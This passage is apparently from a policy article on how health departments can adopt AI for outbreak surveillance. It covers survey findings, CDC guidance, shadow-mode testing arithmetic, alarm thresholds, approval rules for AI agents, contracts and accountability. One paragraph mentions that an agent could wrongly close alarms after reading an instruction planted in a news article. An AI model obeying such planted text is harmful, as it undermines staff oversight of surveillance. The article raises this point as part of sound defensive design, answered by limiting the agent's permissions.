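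| Uses AI for anomaly detection, surveillance or prediction | 6 | 14% |
| Does not use AI | 14 | 32% |
| Lacks guidance on AI in public health | 28 | 64% |
| Lacks staff with the right skills | 24 | 55% |
| Worries about the accuracy of AI-based data | 20 | 45% |
| Lacks evaluations of uses that others have tested | 12 | 27% |

The counts are more reliable than the published percentages. ASTHO gives the number of agencies as 41, but most of its percentages are correct only if the total is 44, the largest number that answered any question. It reports the 16 agencies with enterprise AI tools (tools bought or built for a whole organisation) as 32%, although 16 of 44 is 36%. The number of agencies without AI is 14 in one question and 15 in another.

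Twenty-eight agencies had an AI policy, but 23 of them were following one for the whole state government. Such a policy may restrict what a clerk can paste into a chatbot, but it probably doesn't cover what an epidemiologist should do when a model misses a measles outbreak. ASTHO also writes that Minnesota and California use AI that can identify outbreaks weeks ahead of traditional systems, but it gives no data to support this.

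Departments will find few examples of AI use in the research. Harrison, Tatton and colleagues (2026) screened 5,400 records for *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* and found eight reports of AI that public-health organisations in high-income countries had actually used. They excluded outbreaks and local disease modelling, and their search ended in July 2025, so the review can't show how many departments use AI to detect outbreaks.

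Three of the tools in those eight reports have since disappeared: WHO's health chatbot, a Canadian COVID-19 chatbot and an app that checked photos for signs of mpox. Another tool, a South Korean chatbot that phones socially isolated people and tells public workers about possible problems, both saved and created work. It found needs that workers might have missed, but some people didn't pick up, apparently because they disliked talking to an AI, and workers had to call them back to make sure they were safe.

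There is even less evidence on decisions by political leaders and senior health officials. *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making* (Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues, 2026) included only seven studies from an initial 13,239 records, and all seven were about COVID-19. None compared decisions made with and without AI or measured whether people's health improved. Governments may have used AI without publishing about it, and the review included only work in English.

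### What CDC's guidance covers

CDC's *AI Strategy* for fiscal years 2026 to 2030 aims for faster adoption, stronger governance, better data platforms and a trained workforce. CDC plans to pilot AI agents, develop controls for AI systems from outside suppliers, and publish resources for state and local departments. The strategy has no numerical targets, so it will be hard to judge in 2030 whether it worked.

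One of the 2026 goals in CDC's data strategy is to form at least one partnership with an AI company to give state and local departments access to the technology, according to Network for Public Health Law's *AI in Public Health Data Modernization* (2026). The article warns that the departments that already have the most resources will probably be best able to use CDC's guidance.

CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* advises departments to hold off on generative AI if they have unresolved privacy concerns, no clear governance or nobody to review the output. Otherwise, it advises them to win their leaders' support, get secure tools, write a policy, train staff and track the results. CDC states that its principles for using AI are "not requirements".

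This is sensible advice for office work, the source of most of CDC's examples. One state health agency used AI to summarise planning meetings, which cut the time per session from an estimated seven hours to about 1.5. CDC estimates that its own chatbot saves more than 41,000 staff hours a year, equal to about 20 full-time jobs. That estimate comes from an unpublished analysis that combined usage data with industry benchmarks, so it is rough at best. The guidance does not explain how to test an outbreak detector or set its alarm threshold.

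CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* covers only "deep research" tools, which search the web in many steps and write a report with citations. CDC advises against using them for tasks that need surveillance databases, health records or precise statistics, such as modelling an outbreak. CDC also says a qualified person should check the sources and conclusions, and someone should be accountable for the final product. It lists interpreting laws as a job for professional judgement, but one of its own sample prompts asks the tool to decide whether CDC may accept the terms of an agreement.

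Neither document has rules for agents that work inside a surveillance system, for example by opening case files or contacting laboratories. Agents made up almost 10% of CDC's roughly 100 AI uses in 2025, according to FedScoop's *CDC targets agentic AI use in new AI strategy*. State and local departments will have to write many of their own rules.

### Choosing a task and checking the data

In a commentary described in CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that industry-driven AI can't currently be used ethically or responsibly in public health systems, citing weak regulation, poor vetting and biased data. The strength of their argument depends on how a department uses AI. It is strongest for chatbots that give health advice directly to the public. It is weaker for a program that sorts laboratory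 reports for an epidemiologist, because a trained person can catch its mistakes before they affect anyone.

A department should start with a delay or backlog it has measured, rather than with a product it must find a use for, so that it has something to compare the result with. For example, if it knows that laboratory reports wait two days for someone to enter them, it can check later whether the wait has shortened.

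The best first tasks for AI are those where staff can easily notice and correct errors. The UK Health Security Agency, for example, tested software that ranks scientific papers by likely relevance. Harrison and colleagues report that in one review, all the papers staff eventually used were in the first 32% of the list. Staff could check this by reading the rest of the list. Dismissing outbreak alarms is a much worse first task, because nobody would see which alarms the software had wrongly dismissed.

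Next, staff should check the data the tool will use. They should spend a few weeks counting missing files and blank fields for each hospital, and fix the worst faults before the test begins. They should also ask the supplier whether its training data resemble their own. A detector trained on data from large city hospitals may do badly at a rural hospital with six emergency visits a day.

### Testing in shadow mode

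Shadow mode means running a system on live data without acting on its output, to compare it with current practice. Hospitals already test AI this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project in which radiologists and other clinicians could not see the software's results, so its mistakes could not affect patients. The project team reviewed the results afterwards.

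No standard method exists for such tests, even in hospitals. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found researchers run them and measure the results in very different ways. A health department therefore has to write its own test plan, and should do so before it sees any alarms.

In an illustrative example, a detector raises 45 alarms in three months, and each takes 1.5 hours to check. Eight outbreaks occur in that time. Six of the alarms are real, each pointing to a different outbreak.

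positive predictive value = 6 ÷ 45 = 13%

sensitivity = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%

checking time = 45 × 1.5 = 67.5 hours

That is about 11 hours of checking for each real outbreak. The department still can't tell whether the detector is worth having, because it doesn't know whether or when staff would have found the same outbreaks without it. The answer could differ between two departments with these same results, giving them good reason to make opposite decisions.

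| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks the software found | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Outbreaks staff found without it | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Outbreaks only the software found | 0 | 2 |
| Outbreaks both found, but the software found first | 1, by one day | 3, by an average of five days |
| Time spent checking alarms | 67.5 hours | 67.5 hours |

Department A would spend 67.5 hours every three months to learn about one outbreak one day earlier. Department B would find two outbreaks it would otherwise have missed and detect three others earlier. The value of earlier detection depends on the disease. Detecting an outbreak five days earlier could save lives if a cooling tower is still spreading *Legionella*, but it would make little difference if the source was food at a wedding and the guests have all recovered.

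To make this comparison, staff have to record the date they first suspected each outbreak, without seeing the software's alarms. Someone else should receive and check the alarms and keep them from the investigators, unless one points to something as serious as botulism and nobody seems to be investigating. In that case, the checker should tell the investigators at once and note the date. The comparison loses one clean result, but withholding the alarm could delay help for patients.

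The department also has to define an outbreak beforehand. *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems* scores detectors day by day. By that measure, a detector that flags a ten-day outbreak only on the last day has a sensitivity of 10%. If the department counts whole outbreaks instead, the same detector scores 100%, even though its alarm came too late to be useful. Recording the date of the first alarm avoids the problems with both measures.

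The figure of eight outbreaks is also uncertain, because it includes only those that somebody found. In Department B, the software found four of the six outbreaks that staff found, or two-thirds, plus two that staff missed. If the six it found were also two-thirds of all outbreaks, the true total was 6 ÷ ⅔ = 9, and neither staff nor software found the ninth. The total could well be higher, because both tend to find large outbreaks and miss small ones.

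Eight outbreaks are also too few to measure the detector's sensitivity precisely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. To include more outbreaks, the department could extend the test or run the software on past outbreaks, using the data as they stood at the time.

A health department needs an experiment to find out whether earlier alarms lead to smaller outbreaks, because nobody acts on the alarms in shadow mode. *A trial of automated outbreak detection to reduce hospital pathogen spread* randomly assigned 82 US hospitals to groups to test whether automated detection would reduce the size of outbreaks. All the hospitals followed a response protocol once they detected an outbreak, which helped to isolate the effect of detection. HealthITAnalytics reported mixed results in *Surveillance tool has mixed impact on hospital outbreak response*, although a CDC official said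 the results showed that early detection and quick action can stop outbreaks from growing. A state could run a similar trial by switching on a new detector in a randomly chosen half of its counties first.

### Setting thresholds to match the staff

The detector in the example needs about five hours of checking a week. If the department can spare only four, it has 52 hours over the three months, enough for 34 of the 45 alarms. If staff skip 11 alarms at random, they will probably miss one or two of the six real outbreaks. The software's sensitivity would still be 75%, but the department would act on only about 55% to 60% of outbreaks.

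The department can raise the alarm threshold, find more staff time, or rank the alarms so that staff can skip the lowest-ranked ones. Ranking also helps when alarms arrive in bunches, as they often do in winter. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues) reports that even sophisticated thresholds needed constant retuning, which was not feasible on a national scale.

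Diseases for which a single case is an emergency should bypass the ranking. The department should also record how many alarms go unchecked. If that number grows every month, the department needs more staff or fewer alarms, and a better algorithm may not help.

### Naming who decides

The epidemiologist on duty should decide whether an alarm becomes an investigation. A named official should approve any change to the alarm threshold, because the threshold affects how many outbreaks the department misses. Someone must also have the authority to switch the software off, including at weekends. Only 19 agencies in ASTHO's survey said their AI policies covered evaluation and accountability.

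Staff also need a rule for when a doctor's report conflicts with the software's output. If a doctor phones about four patients with the same unusual rash and the software shows nothing, staff should investigate anyway. The doctor has seen the patients, and their records may not have reached the software yet.

Before launch, the department should compare the tool's performance across hospitals, languages and groups of patients. Eight outbreaks are far too few for this comparison, so staff should test how well the tool recognises individual confirmed cases. The official who approves the launch should decide in advance how large a gap in performance would delay it. Otherwise the department will be under strong pressure to go ahead whatever the results, because it will already have paid for the software.

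### After launch

Monitoring has to continue for as long as the department uses the tool. Joshi's team typically changed its method about once a month as the data changed. If a department never adjusts its detector, the detector's performance will probably decline.

The department can write down in advance what would make it pause the software, such as two missed outbreaks in three months, or a week in which alarms double but positive laboratory tests do not. Other organisations' experience won't help much in choosing these limits. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in healthcare, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice. The first limits will be guesses, and the department should revise them as it learns.

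A manual fallback is easy to keep at first, because the old method is still running during the shadow test. It is more likely to disappear a year or two later, when experienced staff have left and nobody remembers how to produce the weekly count. Twice a year, the department could switch the software off for a day and time staff as they find the new cases, count them and call the clinics. This drill would also show whether the clinics' phone numbers still work.

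Health departments should disclose their use of AI in enough detail to be useful. The US CDC says on its website that it sometimes uses generative AI to help create public content and that experts review the material. This notice is better than none, but it doesn't identify which pages AI helped to write. The Australian CDC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement* explains how the agency uses AI. The agency has also appointed officials who are accountable for carrying out AI policy.

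A department could publish what data a surveillance tool uses, which decisions it influences, who checks its output and how it performed in shadow mode. The department should also find out whether state law treats staff members' exchanges with AI as public records, a question raised in the Network for Public Health Law's *Generative AI and Health Departments* (2025). If it does, the department needs to keep those exchanges, and staff should know that a journalist may read them.

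### Which actions should an AI agent need approval for?

An agent should need more approval when its action is hard to undo or affects people outside the department. A bad draft wastes a few minutes, but a false notice to a school can frighten hundreds of parents before anyone corrects it. The table gives one reasonable set of rules.

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Reading permitted records, counting files or searching public sources | None for each action, but the system logs what the agent opened |
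| Drafting a case summary, letter or interview questions | A staff member reviews the draft before anyone uses it |
| Reminding a laboratory that its reports are late | An official approves the wording, the recipients and a daily limit in advance |
| Merging patient records, changing a case's status or closing an alarm | A staff member approves each change |
| Contacting a patient, notifying another agency or issuing a public warning | A named official approves each message |
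| Changing an alarm threshold or the agent's own permissions | The agent cannot do this |

Jay Varma proposes in Healthbeat letting AI agents phone laboratories to remind them to report. This seems reasonable, since a mistaken reminder does little harm. But if a fault in the department's own computers makes it look as if 200 laboratories have stopped reporting, an agent could phone all of them in one morning. A limit of ten calls a day would give staff time to notice the fault.

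The department should enforce these limits through the permissions on the agent's account. An agent that is only told not to close alarms may still close them if it misunderstands the instruction or reads a conflicting one planted in a news article. It can't close them if its account lacks permission.

Requiring staff to approve an AI agent's changes works only if they have time to check them. Suppose an agent proposes 150 record merges a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, for a total of five hours. If the department allows one hour, staff will start clicking "approve" without looking. It would be safer for the department to let the software merge records automatically when the patient number, name and birth date all match, check a random sample of those merges, and ask staff to approve only the doubtful ones.

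### What to put in the contract

A department has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, and loses much of it once its staff depend on the product. It should therefore agree on the main terms before the shadow test, even if it buys the product only afterwards.

| Term | What the department should ask for | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Data ownership | The department owns its records, staff corrections and alarm history, and the supplier may not reuse them without permission | The supplier sells the department's work back to it or uses patient data for other purposes |
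| Audit rights | The department may test the system on its own cases, inspect the logs and publish the results | Nobody can find out why the system missed an outbreak |
| Notice of model changes | The supplier gives 60 days' notice and keeps the old version running alongside the new one | An update changes the number of alarms overnight, and staff mistake it for a change in disease |
| Exit | The supplier keeps the service running for six months after the contract ends, exports everything in a common format and confirms deletion | The department loses years of baseline data or has no detector in the middle of winter |

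Suppliers may refuse some of these terms. A small company that builds its product on a large AI company's model may not control when that model changes. In that case, the department could ask the supplier to report a change as soon as it learns of one, and department staff could rerun a fixed set of test records every week. If the results shift without notice, staff will at least know that something has changed.

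Audit rights matter most when the supplier keeps its method secret. A department can measure how many outbreaks a system finds without seeing the code, which the supplier may have good commercial reasons to withhold. But the department does need permission to test the system and to share the results with other departments. ASTHO found that 12 agencies considered the lack of evaluation data an obstacle, and contracts that ban publication would make that shortage worse.

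### Shared services for small departments

A small county can't do all of this alone. Joshi and colleagues' system needed three data reviewers, three engineers and three specialists in statistical methods, who met at least every two weeks for 18 months. Many local departments have fewer than nine employees.

States or groups of counties could share the software, the contract and the technical staff. Sharing also makes testing quicker. A county with one outbreak every three months would need two years to observe eight, while eight such counties together would need three months. The combined result could still hide a county where the system works badly, so each county should review its own missed outbreaks.

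Local staff should keep investigating the alarms, since they know the schools, clinics and restaurants. The agreement has to specify who receives each alarm and how quickly they must respond. Otherwise the county and the state may each assume that the other is checking it. A shared system can fail everywhere at once, so each county needs its own manual fallback.

Money is another obstacle. The Network for Public Health Law identifies two federal programmes that may pay for some AI projects, one for data systems and one for rural health, but says funding is very limited. A state that can afford only one should probably pay for shared technical staff before it buys another product, because staff can test free tools and any new product would need someone to test it.

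### Training without losing skills

Training should cover the mistakes staff will encounter. They need to practise comparing an extracted case count with the original report, recognising a surge caused by a late file, and explaining why most alarms from a useful detector can be false. A general course on writing prompts won't teach these skills. ASTHO reports that only 11 agencies had policies covering leadership and workforce readiness, although 24 lacked the skills they needed.

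Staff can also lose skills when they rely on software that works. New epidemiologists learn what an unusual case looks like by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If AI reads all the reports, new staff may never learn this, and they will then be poor at catching the AI's errors.

The department can check the software's accuracy and help its epidemiologists stay in practice with the same exercise. Each epidemiologist could classify 25 randomly chosen reports a month by hand, without seeing the AI's answers. Four epidemiologists would give the department 100 reports a month to compare with the AI's answers. At three minutes a report, this would take each person 75 minutes a month.

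Managers should also decide in advance how staff will use the time they save. If the software frees ten hours a week and managers cut ten hours of staff time, nobody will be available to handle the extra alarms. Using at least some of the time for phone calls and visits makes more sense.

### Who answers for a missed outbreak?

A health department remains responsible to the public for its surveillance, no matter who supplied the software. But an outbreak can go unnoticed for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

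| What happened | Who should explain it |
|---|---|
| No clinic or laboratory reported the cases | The officials responsible for data collection |
| The data arrived, but the software raised no alarm | The official who approved the software and its threshold, with the supplier's help |
| The software raised an alarm, but nobody checked it | The manager who decides how many staff check alarms |
| A reviewer checked the alarm and dismissed it | The reviewer and the manager who set the procedure |

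The department can tell these cases apart only if it has recorded what data the software had that day, which version was running, what score it gave and who saw the alarm. Without those records, the reviewer is likely to get the blame, because the reviewer's decision is the easiest one to find.

Blaming reviewers for reasonable mistakes would make surveillance worse. A reviewer who fears punishment for dismissing a real alarm will send every doubtful one to the investigators, who will have no time for the serious ones. If a reviewer dismissed a real alarm after following the agreed procedure, and had 80 others to check that day, the department should change the procedure or the workload.

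The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the Network for Public Health Law describes the legal environment for health departments as opaque and confusing. A contract can make a supplier pay for breaking a promise, such as a promise to report outages, but it is unlikely to make the supplier pay for every outbreak the software misses, because no software detects them all.

### How PH-RAIC compares

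The Public Health Responsible AI Capability framework (PH-RAIC), which Zahid and colleagues published in May 2026, covers many of the same topics. It divides the work into four areas.

| Area of PH-RAIC | Steps it covers | What a department still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic governance | Choosing a task and naming who decides | Who can act at night or at a weekend |
| Data and infrastructure | Checking data and protecting privacy | Contract terms for model changes and exit |
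| Equity and public engagement | Subgroup audits and disclosure | How large a gap between groups would delay a launch |
| Oversight from testing to retirement | Review before launch, monitoring and decommissioning | Comparison with staff in shadow mode, and drills without the software |

The framework is useful as a list of questions. In one scenario, a state considers buying a detector that a supplier trained on national data. Zahid and colleagues would have the state ask who is accountable if the detector misses an outbreak, whether it works as well in small rural hospitals as in large urban ones, and when to stop using it. A department could ask a supplier all of these questions at the first meeting.

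Its suggested targets are less convincing. One is for at least 80% of AI systems in operation to have people assigned to govern them, which would allow one in five to run with nobody clearly responsible. Another, for safety-critical systems, is an average of less than 72 hours between detecting an incident and documenting a response. That is too slow if an outbreak detector stops working on a Friday evening. Zahid and colleagues present the targets as illustrations for agencies to adapt, and a department should set stricter ones for surveillance.

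Most of the targets also count documents and meetings. A department could meet every target even if its detector never found an outbreak before its staff did. Nine experts reviewed the framework and judged its four areas relevant, but no agency has yet tested whether using it leads to better decisions.

PH-RAIC adds consultation with the people whom the alarms affect, which a technical test would leave out. Zahid and colleagues suggest involving clinicians and community representatives in reviewing how alerts work, partly because an alert could bring more enforcement to a neighbourhood. Residents will probably cooperate with investigators if they expect an alarm to bring nurses and free tests, but some will stop reporting illness if they expect inspectors and fines, leaving the detector with less data.
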